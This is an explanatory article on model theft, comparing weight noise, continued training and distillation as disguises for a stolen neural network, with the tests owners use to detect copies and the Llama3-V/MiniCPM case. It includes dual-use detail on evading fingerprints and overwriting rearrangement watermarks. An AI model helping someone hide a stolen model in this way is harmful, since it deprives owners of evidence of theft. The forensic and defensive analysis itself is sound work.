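# How a stolen neural network can be disguised: weight noise, continued training and distillation

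## What does someone who copies a model have to hide?

Model stealing is the copying of a trained neural network without its owner's permission. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers found in training, called weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The weights are expensive to produce, but they fit in a file that can leak. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the file can run the model almost at once, but the owner may recognise it, so the thief has a reason to alter the copy first. The owner then has to work out whether a suspect model came from theirs.

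### What is in the file

*MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) describes a small classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. The network has five layers. The first holds the brightness of each pixel, which is 784 numbers for an MNIST image (the paper prints 728, presumably a slip). Three hidden layers of 32 neurons each follow, then a last layer of ten neurons, one for each digit. A hidden neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and adds another learned number called a bias. It passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Biases are usually counted as weights too, which gives the network about 27,500 weights.

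The ten totals in the last layer can be any size, so they go through a function called softmax, which turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each total and dividing by the sum of the ten results. A blurry seven might get 0.90 for "7" and 0.10 for "1". The network's answer, called its label, is the digit with the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of test images, none of them used in training, that the network labels correctly. This network reached 98.4%, or about 160 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test images. Large language models also end with a softmax, but theirs gives the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary comes next (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*).

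Accuracy is a coarse measure of whether two networks behave alike. Suppose an altered copy gives that same blurry image 0.80 for "7" and 0.20 for "1". The label and the accuracy stay the same, but the probabilities have changed, and KL divergence measures that change. For original probabilities $p$ and altered ones $q$, it is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two are identical and about 0.037 in this example.

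Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to improve the network's answers. Two networks that start from different random weights can end up equally accurate with quite different weights. Even networks that start from the same weights can end up almost unrelated. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compared two runs of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, that began with the same weights and trained on almost the same text. The runs finished 1.55 apart on a distance scale where zero means no difference that matters and about 1.57 means no relation at all. A close match between two models' weights is therefore much better explained by shared lineage, the chain of earlier models from whose weights a model was developed, than by similar training data.

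### Taking the weights, or only the answers

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and the experts it interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A thief who has the weights needs little more than computing power to run the model and knowledge of how its layers fit together, which may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND estimated that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Nobody can then restrict or monitor how the thief uses the model.

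A model can be copied without a break-in. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The chief executive of the French company Mistral soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed this origin by examining the weights. In other cases, the owner has published the weights under a licence and someone breaks its terms. Xu and colleagues give the example of Llama3-V, whose makers derived it from another team's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, released it in 2024 without proper credit, and withdrew it after public scrutiny.

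A model can also be imitated through a paid interface, while the seller keeps the weights. Customers send questions and receive answers, and some train their own models on those answers. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models in this way since at least late 2024, against the sellers' terms of use.

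RAND lists this kind of imitation among its 38 routes, but the imitator has no copied file to add noise to or train further. The imitator's model has its own weights from the start, so any resemblance to the original is in its behaviour. A thief who has the weights can do everything the imitator can and can also edit the weights directly, so only theft of the weights makes all three of the usual disguises possible.

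### What the owner can look for

The most direct evidence of copying is a resemblance between the two models' weights. A weight-based test measures how close they are, so the owner, or an auditor both sides trust, needs the suspect's file. This is easy to get if anyone can download the model, as with Miqu, but impossible if the model runs behind somebody else's interface, unless the operator cooperates or a court intervenes.

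Comparing two model files number by number can miss a copy, because someone can change the numbers without changing any output. They can swap two hidden neurons along with all their connections, or double a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Modern weight-based tests account for these changes. Zhu and colleagues first match up the neurons of the two models. Ritch compares quantities that these changes don't affect, and measured distances below 0.00001 between models and their rearranged copies.

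An output-based test doesn't require access to the suspect model's file. The owner gives the suspect model chosen inputs and compares its answers with the original's. Shared correct answers prove little, since any decent digit classifier will label a clear seven correctly. Shared mistakes are much better evidence, and *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) presents about the simplest test based on them. The owner shows the suspect an image that the original gets wrong and flags the suspect if it gives the same wrong answer. On two existing benchmarks for image classifiers, this test did about as well as far more elaborate methods.

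A simple calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose the owner's digit reader and an unrelated one are each 98.4% accurate and disagree on 2.4% of all images, so a random image has a 2.4% chance of telling them apart. For an image that the owner's model gets wrong, the chance is at least (0.024 − 0.016) / 0.016, or 50%, by a bound that Godinot and colleagues prove.

The shared-mistakes test needs only labels. Other output-based tests need the few most likely labels, the full probabilities, or even gradients, which show how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Ritch points out that output-based methods cannot distinguish a model derived from the owner's weights from one that learned to mimic the answers of the owner's model. This is a serious limitation for an owner whose complaint is that a file was stolen.

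Matching weights and matching mistakes are both fingerprints, features that arose in ordinary training and happen to identify the model. A watermark is a mark that the owner plants on purpose before releasing the model. Often it is a preset and implausible answer to a secret input: show the network one particular image and it replies with something no honestly trained network would. To check for this the owner only has to be able to query the suspect. Other watermarks sit in the weights themselves, and reading them takes the file. (Xu and colleagues stretch the word "fingerprint" to cover such marks too; "planted fingerprint" keeps the difference visible.)

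An owner has to add a watermark before the model is stolen, and some kinds are useless against weight theft. Xu and colleagues note that if the owner's software adds the watermark while the model is choosing its words, the watermark disappears when a thief runs the same weights with other software. Mistral had watermarked the Miqu file before it leaked, according to the company's chief executive.

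Any of these checks can also flag an innocent party's model as a copy. The false positive rate is the share of independently made models that a test wrongly flags.

### Three disguises

Szentannai and colleagues considered a thief who tries to hide the copy by adding noise to the weights, training the network further on arbitrary data, or distilling it into a new one. They tested these three methods on their digit classifier. They mainly wanted to build a fragile version of the network that such changes would ruin, so the ordinary classifier serves mostly as a comparison.

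Adding noise means shifting every weight by a small random amount. Relative noise is the size of the random change divided by the typical size of the weights. At 5%, a weight of 0.40 moves up or down by about 0.02. The thief needs only the stolen file, without any data or training, and the copy may work almost as well as the original. At 5% noise, the ordinary digit classifier lost no more than 0.2% of its accuracy, averaged over 25 measurements. But that is a very small network on a very easy task, so it would be rash to assume the same figure for a language model.

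Continued training trains the stolen weights further on other data. People call it fine-tuning when it is short and aimed at a task, and continued pretraining when it is long and broad. The thief needs some data, but it need not be the owner's or even make sense. Szentannai and colleagues tried both the original digits and randomly chosen labels. Each training step moves the weights in a direction that improves the answers on the new data, so the changes have a structure that noise lacks. A fine-tune may take minutes, whereas by Zhu and colleagues' count, 750 billion tokens of further training separate Llemma, a mathematical language model, from its ancestor Llama 2, which is 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. Many people continue training a model without trying to hide anything. Most open language models are built from other language models, according to Ritch, so a useful test of origin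 has to work after continued training whether or not a thief is involved.

Distillation is the most thorough of the three disguises. The thief sets up a new network, the student, usually with fresh random weights, and trains it to reproduce the outputs of the stolen one, the teacher. This takes a supply of inputs for the teacher and enough computing power to train a network more or less from scratch. Szentannai and colleagues used a million random inputs to train students that replaced the hidden layers. They report the resulting accuracies only for the fragile versions of the network, so their experiment does not show how good a distilled copy of the ordinary classifier would have been. A thief who already has the weights might pay for a second training run, even though the new model will at best do what the first one did, because the student's weights were never the owner's. Zhu and colleagues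 accordingly count a student with its own random start as independent of its teacher, even if it learned everything from the teacher's outputs.

All three disguises are useful only if the copy still works afterwards. Many different sets of weights give nearly the same outputs, so a thief can hope to change the weights a lot while barely changing the outputs. Disguising the outputs is harder because they are part of the evidence but also what made the model worth stealing. The thief would like to remove the inherited mistakes and keep the right answers, but that requires knowing which are which, and someone with enough correct labels to know that has less need to steal a model. How useful a disguise is depends on how much a given amount of noise or training reduces the copy's accuracy and its resemblance to the original.

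## How much does noise on the weights change what a model does?

Adding noise replaces each weight $w$ with $w + e$, where $e$ is a random number that averages zero. With proportional noise, which Szentannai and colleagues used on their digit classifier, the typical size of $e$ is a fixed fraction of the weight's size. Fixed-size noise draws every $e$ from the same bell curve, whose standard deviation σ sets the noise level, so small weights change by a larger fraction than big ones.

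### Why small noise does little harm

Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training data. If the loss is the height of a landscape and the weights are the coordinates, training ends near the bottom of a valley, where the ground is almost level. Adding a little noise to the weights is a short step in a random direction, so it hardly changes the loss. The change is larger when the valley curves more sharply.

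For a single weight, the standard approximation is

$$L(w+e) \approx L(w) + L'(w)\,e + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(w)\,e^2,$$

where $L'$ is the slope and $L''$ the curvature. At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero. Even if training stopped a little short of the bottom, noise pushes uphill as often as downhill, so the slope term averages to zero. The curvature term can't cancel in this way because $e^2$ is never negative. Its average is σ², which makes the expected rise in the loss half the curvature times σ².

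With many weights, the curvatures form a huge square table called the Hessian, with a row and a column for each weight. An entry on the diagonal measures how sharply the loss curves when one weight moves alone. The other entries measure how the effects of two weights interact, and these average out if the noise on each weight is independent. Only the diagonal is left:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+e)] - L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

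The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$. By the same argument, proportional noise of relative size $t$ gives $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sum_i H_{ii}w_i^2$. Either way, the damage grows with the square of the noise, so going from 5% noise to 10% quadruples it.

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for language models in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*. Their measure is perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick from six equally likely ones. If layer $l$ has relative error $t_l$, perplexity rises by about $\sum_l \alpha_l t_l^2$, where $\alpha_l$ depends on the layer but not on what caused the error. The theorem also covers errors that aren't random, but for those they had to assume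 that the interactions between weights are small. They could check this assumption only on samples of weights from a small model, because the Hessian of a single 768-by-768 matrix has about 350 billion entries.

The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the noise or faster, so it fails once the noise is large. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) therefore describes the theorem as a local justification. The formula also covers only random noise. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) searched for the most harmful direction to move the weights of three language models. Moving the weights that way wiped out every ability they tested, even at the smallest step they plotted. Random noise almost never points in that direction. Models that give the same answers can also differ in how much noise they tolerate.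 The fragile version of Szentannai and colleagues' classifier gives the same answers as the ordinary one but collapses under noise well below 1%.

### What 5% noise would cost a language model

At 5% noise, the ordinary digit classifier made at most about 20 extra mistakes in 10,000 images. For a language model, the best guide is the rounding that people already do to save memory. A released model usually stores each weight in 16 bits. Storing it in 8 or 4 bits means rounding it to one of 256 or 16 levels, and the rounding error behaves much like noise. Malinovskii and colleagues used random noise in place of rounding error when they estimated how sensitive each layer is.

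If the weights follow a bell curve, rounding them to the best choice of 16 levels leaves a relative error of just under 10%. Malinovskii and colleagues stored Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this way, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.61 to 6.14. By the square law, 5% noise in every layer should raise it by about 0.14, to 5.75. Storing the weights in 8 bits should raise it by only about 0.002, since 255 equal steps are 17 times finer than 15 across the same range, and the damage should be 289 times smaller.

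So 5% noise probably also does Llama little harm. This is an extrapolation, but it stays within the range where the theorem's predictions for Llama matched the measured perplexity, which extends down to about 3 bits per weight. It may not hold for other networks. *AnalogNAS-Bench* (2025) compared many small image classifiers and found only a weak correlation (0.34) between their tolerance of rounding and their tolerance of the noise in analog chips, which store weights as imprecise physical quantities.

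### A flat stretch, then a collapse

Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a Mistral model of similar size. They then tested the models on general knowledge, school mathematics and programming, and checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. The scores barely changed until the noise reached a certain level, and then they collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. For Qwen, they established with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves the refusal score exactly unchanged in more than 90% of random directions.

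Benchmark scores that stay flat and then collapse don't look like a square law. The difference comes from the scoring, because accuracy changes only when the damage is large enough to change an answer. When Chen and colleagues used scores based on the probabilities instead, the curve was smooth. An examiner checking whether someone has added noise to a model should therefore look at its probabilities before its benchmark scores.

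Image models can fail just as abruptly. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) simulated ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, on analog hardware. The unmodified model classified about 44% of images correctly at the default noise level, but was close to its full accuracy at half that level. Some of the lost accuracy came from hardware errors other than weight noise.

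No single percentage of noise is safe for every model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the basins widened as models grew, and a Qwen model with half a billion weights had no clear basin at all. Longer training has the opposite effect. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small language models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and then added noise. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in the models that had trained for longer, which in terms of the formula means that the valley gets steeper as training goes on. Past a certain point, the noisy copy of a longer-trained model was worse than the noisy copy of a shorter-trained one.

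The training method also affects how well a network tolerates noise. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) tested two alternatives to ordinary training on an image classifier, one that steers towards flat regions of the loss and one that adds noise to the weights during training. Both made the network more tolerant of simulated hardware noise.

### What changes first

Noise changes close decisions first. A classifier's label flips only if the noise reverses the order of its two highest totals. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 correspond to totals 2.2 apart, while 0.52 and 0.48 correspond to totals only 0.08 apart, so noise that shifts the gap by 0.1 can flip the second decision but not the first. Many of a classifier's mistakes are presumably close calls, so as noise increases, the inherited mistakes that an owner looks for may change somewhat sooner than the correct answers do. The drop in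 accuracy understates how many labels have changed, since some flips turn a wrong answer into a right one.

A language model chooses a token at every step, so a long output contains many close choices. Suppose noise changes one choice in a hundred. A 100-token answer then has a 63% chance of differing somewhere from the original model's, and a 300-token answer has a 95% chance. After the first difference, the two models are continuing different texts, so their outputs can diverge further.

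Noise can change a model's wording without making its answers worse. Chen and colleagues saw noisy models build their sentences differently, even when the models always chose the most probable token, and still reach the correct answer. If a suspect model's long answers don't match the original's word for word, that is very weak evidence that the suspect isn't a copy.

Noise damages some abilities more easily than others, and the most vulnerable abilities differ between models. Programming was among the first to decline in Llama and Qwen, perhaps because one wrong token can stop a program from running. In the Mistral model, refusal of harmful requests weakened well before general knowledge did. A noisy copy could therefore pass a test of general knowledge and still be less safe than the original.

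Rare knowledge also seems to degrade early, though the evidence is less direct. Malinovskii and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B after rounding its weights more and more coarsely. The table shows their results for a common storage format called Normal Float. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and PiQA tests everyday physical common sense.

| Bits per weight | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | PiQA (%) |
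|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.61 | 65.4 | 80.0 |
| 4.25 | 5.96 | 64.1 | 78.9 |
| 4.02 | 6.23 | 62.7 | 79.3 |
| 3.25 | 7.68 | 55.8 | 78.0 |

At 3.25 bits the model had lost almost ten points on MMLU but only two on PiQA. Because guessing scores 25% on MMLU and 50% on PiQA, it is fairer to compare how much of its advantage over guessing the model lost, which was about 24% on MMLU and 7% on PiQA. That fits the idea that specialist facts are fragile, but it isn't conclusive, because MMLU questions are also harder, and on hard questions the model's choices between answers are more often close, whether or not the facts involved are rare.

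### Noise as a watermark

Noise shifts a model's choice of words before it does much harm, and an owner can use that. In *GaussMark*, Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025) propose that the owner add noise deliberately. The owner picks one matrix of weights, draws a random number for each weight from a narrow bell curve, and adds it to that weight. The owner keeps the list of random numbers as a secret key. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix the researchers chose has 58 million weights, less than 1% of the model.

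To test a piece of text, the owner goes back to the model without the noise. For each weight in the matrix, the owner computes how much a slight increase would raise the log-probability of that text. These 58 million numbers are the gradient, $g$. The owner then measures how well the gradient lines up with the key $\xi$:

$$\psi = \frac{\langle \xi, g\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator puts the score on a standard scale. If the noisy model wrote the text, the key tends to have raised the weights that make that text more likely, so ψ tends to be positive. If the text has nothing to do with the key, ψ follows the standard bell curve exactly, no matter who or what wrote it, because the key points in a random direction. The owner can therefore set the false positive rate in advance. For example, flagging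 only texts that score above 2.33 gives a rate of 1%.

The owner needs the suspect's text, the original weights and the key to run this output-based test. The test works better on longer texts, which contain more word choices for the noise to influence. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) applied GaussMark to the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B and detected about 89% of English texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Block and colleagues had more trouble with Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini, whose output is more predictable, so there are fewer close word choices for the noise to change. They also found that too much noise makes detection worse, probably because the gradient at the original weights then predicts the noisy model's behavior poorly.

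Block and colleagues report essentially no loss of quality. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score went from 63.0% to 61.1%, Mistral 7B's from 42.9% to 43.2%, and Phi's from 84.2% to 85.5%. An AI judge comparing each marked model with its unmarked version preferred the marked one 45%, 50% and 49% of the time, respectively. These results are good, but Block and colleagues had tried many layers, matrices and noise levels and kept settings that did well on such tests. They chose noise ten times larger for Phi than for Mistral, although Phi is the smaller model, so size alone doesn't determine how much noise a model can tolerate.

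The watermark makes the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, which mostly doesn't show up in the benchmarks. Loss on this text rose by about 0.02 for Mistral and Phi and by 0.06 for Llama. For Llama, that means about 6% more perplexity, the same proportional rise as from storing every weight in 4.25 bits instead of 16. Few users would notice the difference.

Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) proved in *MarkTune* that the expected KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the noise moves the model's output, is at most a constant times the noise variance times the number of noisy weights. They point out that a model can move away from the original without getting worse, since the original was not perfect.

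Block and colleagues designed GaussMark to recognise text written by a model, not to prove that someone stole the model. But its watermark is noise added to the model's weights, so a stolen copy run unchanged will also produce marked text.

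## Does noise hide the copy from someone who can read its weights?

Noise small enough to leave the model working also leaves its weights clearly close to the originals, and an examiner who has both files can measure how close with simple arithmetic. The noise does change nearly every weight, so a program that looks only for exact matches will find almost none.

### The angle between two sets of weights

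The usual measure is cosine similarity. Treat the weights of a layer as one long list of numbers, or equivalently as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each weight. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For an original list $w$ and a suspect list $v$ it is

$$\cos(w,v)=\frac{\langle w,v\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

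The numerator is the same kind of sum as in GaussMark's score. The length of an arrow, $\lVert w\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

If the suspect is a noisy copy, then $v=w+e$ and the numerator becomes $\lVert w\rVert^2+\langle w,e\rangle$. The second part nearly vanishes, because the noise has nothing to do with the weights and its products with them are negative as often as positive. In other words, the noise is almost at right angles to the weights. Pythagoras then gives the length of the noisy arrow as $\lVert w\rVert\sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r$ is the relative noise, and the similarity works out at

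$$\cos(w,w+e)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

With 10% noise, the cosine similarity between the original and noisy weights is 0.995, an angle of less than six degrees. If the noise is as large as the weights, the similarity is 0.71, or 45 degrees.

The cosine between two unrelated layers should be close to zero. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, derives the exact distribution of the cosine between a fixed list of numbers and one that points in a random direction. For a long list of $n$ numbers, this is very nearly a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer, a common size in language models, has about 16.8 million weights, so the standard deviation is 1/4096, or about 0.00024.

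| Relative noise | Cosine similarity to the original | Standard deviations from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 4,091 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 4,076 |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 4,016 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 2,896 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 408 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 |

To make the layer pass for an unrelated one, the thief would have to add noise about a thousand times larger than the weights, which would ruin any model. Rounding Llama's weights to 3.25 bits, a relative error of roughly 20%, already did clear damage, but noise of that size only lowers the similarity to 0.98.

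The figures in the last column assume that unrelated weights point in random directions, which isn't quite true. Training may produce some of the same patterns in unrelated models, which would make their scores scatter more widely. Even if the scatter were a hundred times wider than assumed, a copy with noise as large as its weights would still be 29 standard deviations from chance.

The examiner doesn't need to compare the whole layer. Across 100 weights chosen at random, the correlation between unrelated networks has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a copy with 10% noise is about ten standard deviations from chance on those weights alone. Even if the thief wrecks one layer with heavy noise, the others still match.

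Other measures of similarity can give unrelated models scores well above zero. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) scores pairs of models with CKA, which compares the overall pattern in two sets of numbers instead of matching them one by one. Random noise at a budget of 2% left the score near 1.0. Alterations aimed at the fingerprint lowered it much further than random noise of the same size, but generally made the model worse. With a threshold of 0.9, the test identified 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones. *FNF* (2026), which proposes a rival fingerprint, found high CKA scores even between models that clearly had no common origin. A CKA score of 0.9 is therefore much weaker evidence of a shared origin than a cosine similarity of 0.7 between two large layers.

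### When the neurons are out of order

This comparison assumes that each weight in the suspect's file is in the same place as its counterpart in the original. Reordering the neurons breaks that assumption without changing what the model computes. A random shuffle of 4,096 neurons leaves, on average, only one in its old place, so the cosine similarity drops to about the level of chance.

An examiner can undo the shuffle by matching neurons first, and noise does little to prevent it. Suppose each neuron has 4,096 random incoming weights, and the examiner measures the cosine similarity between one suspect neuron's weights and those of every neuron in the same layer of the original. The similarities for wrong matches are around zero with a standard deviation of 1/64, so the highest of the 4,095 should be about 0.06. The similarity for the right match is 0.995 at 10% noise, and 0.71 even when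 the noise is as large as the weights. Real neurons in a layer resemble each other more than random lists do, so this very wide gap will be narrower in practice. If the neurons of the previous layer are out of order too, the examiner has to work through the network layer by layer from the input.

Some tests skip the matching and compare quantities that reordering cannot change. Xu and colleagues list several such tests, including SELF, which uses the singular values of the attention weights. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and reordering the matrix's rows and columns does not change them.

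Another such quantity comes from attention. To determine how much one token should draw on another, a language model computes a "query" from the first and a "key" from the second and multiplies them. Two weight matrices produce the queries and keys. If someone rotates both matrices in the same way, the rotations cancel in the multiplication and the model's answers don't change. The product of the two matrices doesn't change either, so an examiner can compare this product between models.

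Noise lowers the similarity slightly more for a product of two matrices than for a single matrix, because both factors are noisy. If the matrices are roughly random, the similarity falls to about $1/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.99 at 10% noise ($r = 0.1$) and 0.5 when the noise is as large as the weights ($r = 1$). Both values are too high for a copy to pass for an unrelated model.

A change of shape causes an examiner more trouble. *FNF* gives the example of Solar-10.7B, whose makers built it from the weights of Mistral-7B and increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. Mistral-7B has no layer 40 to compare with Solar's, so the examiner must first work out which layers correspond.

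### A watermark made of rearrangements

An owner can also use harmless rearrangements to trace a leak. In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) consider an owner who gives the same model to many customers and wants to know which of them leaked it. The Miqu leak was a case of this kind. The owner rearranges each customer's file differently. All the files produce the same outputs, but the arrangement identifies the customer.

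Fernandez and colleagues use three kinds of change. The first reorders neurons and attention heads (the units within a layer that each compute their own queries and keys). The second rotates the queries and keys together. The third multiplies some numbers by random factors between 0.1 and 10 and divides the weights that come next by the same factors.

To insert a mark, the owner first generates 256 random changes for each place in the network that can hold one. A byte has 256 possible values, so each byte of the customer's number picks the change for one place. If the first byte is 137, the owner applies change number 137 at the first place. The main experiments used a version of Llama with 7 billion weights in 32 layers. With reordering, each layer holds two bytes, so the whole network holds 64. Inserting the mark requires no training and took a few seconds on ordinary processors.

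To read the mark, the owner needs both the suspect's file and the original. The owner applies each of the 256 possible changes to the original matrix and subtracts each result from the suspect's matrix. The change that leaves the smallest difference gives the byte. This works for the same reason as the cosine test, because the correct arrangement closely resembles the suspect's weights and the other 255 look nearly unrelated to them.

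Fernandez reports how many bytes the owner could still read after several kinds of damage. Pruning here means setting the smallest half of the weights to zero. The main figures come from a fast reading of only 100 rows of each matrix, and those in brackets from the full matrix.

| Type of change | Noise (σ = 1.0) | Rounding to 3 bits | 50% pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
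| Rotating queries and keys | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaling | 100% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| All three together | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

The noise in this test has an absolute standard deviation of 1.0. Weights in a model like this are typically around 0.02, so the relative noise is about 50, and the copy would produce gibberish. By the formula above, its cosine similarity to the original would be only 0.02, but for a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights that is still about 80 standard deviations above chance. This would explain why the full reading recovers almost every byte while the fast one, which uses far fewer numbers, loses many.

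The rounding was harsh too, because Fernandez and colleagues spread the eight levels evenly between the smallest and largest weights in the matrix. A few extreme weights set the range, so most of the others end up on the same few levels.

Even the worst result in the table clearly identifies the customer. An unrelated file would match an average of one byte in 256 by chance, or a quarter of a byte out of 64. Fernandez and colleagues put the probability of eight or so chance matches at about one in a hundred million, and the fast reading of the noisiest copies found about 33 matches. The fine-tuning result is the least certain because it comes from a single model and a short training run, whereas the others are averages over 100 marked models.

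The marks would leave the outputs unchanged if the arithmetic were exact, but the file stores each weight in 16 bits, so rearranging the weights introduces small rounding errors. With all three kinds of change together, 1.8% of the model's next-token choices differed from the original's, presumably where the top two tokens were almost equally likely.

Adding the mark barely affects the model, and for the same reason a thief can overwrite it with almost no loss. Fernandez and colleagues concede that someone who knows the method can scramble the customer's number by rearranging the weights again. The owner could still show that the model is a copy, but not who leaked it. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by tying the mark to the product of the query and key matrices. Its detector uses that product to restore the original order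 of the suspect model's weights, then checks for the mark.

### The case of Llama3-V

Noise as a disguise came up publicly in June 2024. On 29 May, two Stanford undergraduates and a developer from outside the university had announced Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text. According to TechNode, they claimed it could outperform OpenAI's GPT-4V and had cost only $500 to train.

Social media users soon noticed that its code and structure closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, though some variable names were different. The two models also had the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. The user pzc163 opened a discussion on Hugging Face accusing the project of "stealing a lot of academic work".

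Shared code doesn't prove that anyone copied weights, because MiniCPM's code was public and a team could have used it to train its own model. The accusers therefore compared how the two models behaved. The most detailed account of their experiments is *Did Stanford’s Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, a summary on a programming site by the pseudonymous Java Tech Enthusiast, so its figures call for some caution. It reports that MiniCPM's weights ran under Llama3-V's code once someone had renamed the variables, and that MiniCPM with a little Gaussian noise added to its weights behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

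The noise experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because a little noise hardly changes what a model does. A noisy MiniCPM will therefore resemble any model that the original resembles. The result mainly confirms that the two models behaved alike and shows that noise could account for the small differences.

The evidence from the bamboo slips is much stronger. Tsinghua University owns a collection of Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC), written in ink on strips of bamboo. ModelBest's chief executive, Li Dahai, said his team had spent months scanning the characters one by one and labelling them (Zhu and Zhao, 2024, *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model*). The team had not published this data. On 2 June ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V could also read the slips and made the same mistakes as ModelBest's own model.

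Java Tech Enthusiast reports a test on 1,000 images of the slips. MiniCPM got 194 wrong and Llama3-V got 236 wrong, and 182 of those images were the same. If the models' errors had been independent, they would have shared about 46. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence of copying, because some characters are hard for any model to read.

The summary also reports that the two models gave identical answers on 87% of the images, which allows a better check. Both models were right on 752 images, so if they agreed on 870, they must have given the same wrong answer on about 118. Unrelated models may well misread the same faded character, but they are unlikely to misread it as the same wrong character. Llama3-V's 42 extra mistakes are also what we would expect from a slightly damaged copy.

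The Stanford students apologised on X on 3 June, the day after ModelBest's announcement, and said they took full responsibility, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). They said the third developer had written the code and their role had been to promote the model. They had already conceded that the architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*, and they took the model down. They apologised for not checking that the work was original, but the apology didn't mention copied weights.

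A direct comparison of the weights seems to have come last. IT Services Circle, in *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, presents it as new evidence at about the time of the apology and says the differences between the two files looked like random noise. If that order is right, the copied code raised suspicion, and the two models' rare ability to read bamboo slips, with the same mistakes, had largely settled the matter before anyone published a weight comparison. Adding noise could not hide either piece of evidence, because it didn't change the code and was too weak to erase what the model had learned from the slips.

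The simple cosine test is also not enough in this case. ModelBest's co-founder Liu Zhiyuan, quoted by Yicai Global, said that MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 itself started from Meta's Llama 3. An honest team that trained its own model from Llama 3 would also end up with weights close to MiniCPM's, so a similarity near 1 in the language layers would prove only that the two models share an ancestor.

The examiner can deal with this by subtracting Llama 3's weights from both models and comparing the differences. For MiniCPM, the difference is $d$, the change made by ModelBest's training, and for a noisy copy it is $d+e$. The formula is the same as before, except that $r$ is now the size of the noise relative to $d$. If training moved the weights by 2% of their size and the thief added 5% noise, $r$ is 2.5 and the similarity is 0.37. That is lower than before but still about 1,500 standard deviations from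 chance in a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Zero is a less reliable baseline here, because two honest teams training on similar tasks might move the weights in partly similar directions. Parts that ModelBest trained from scratch avoid this problem, because no honest rival could have inherited them from Llama 3.

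## What does continued training change in a copied model?

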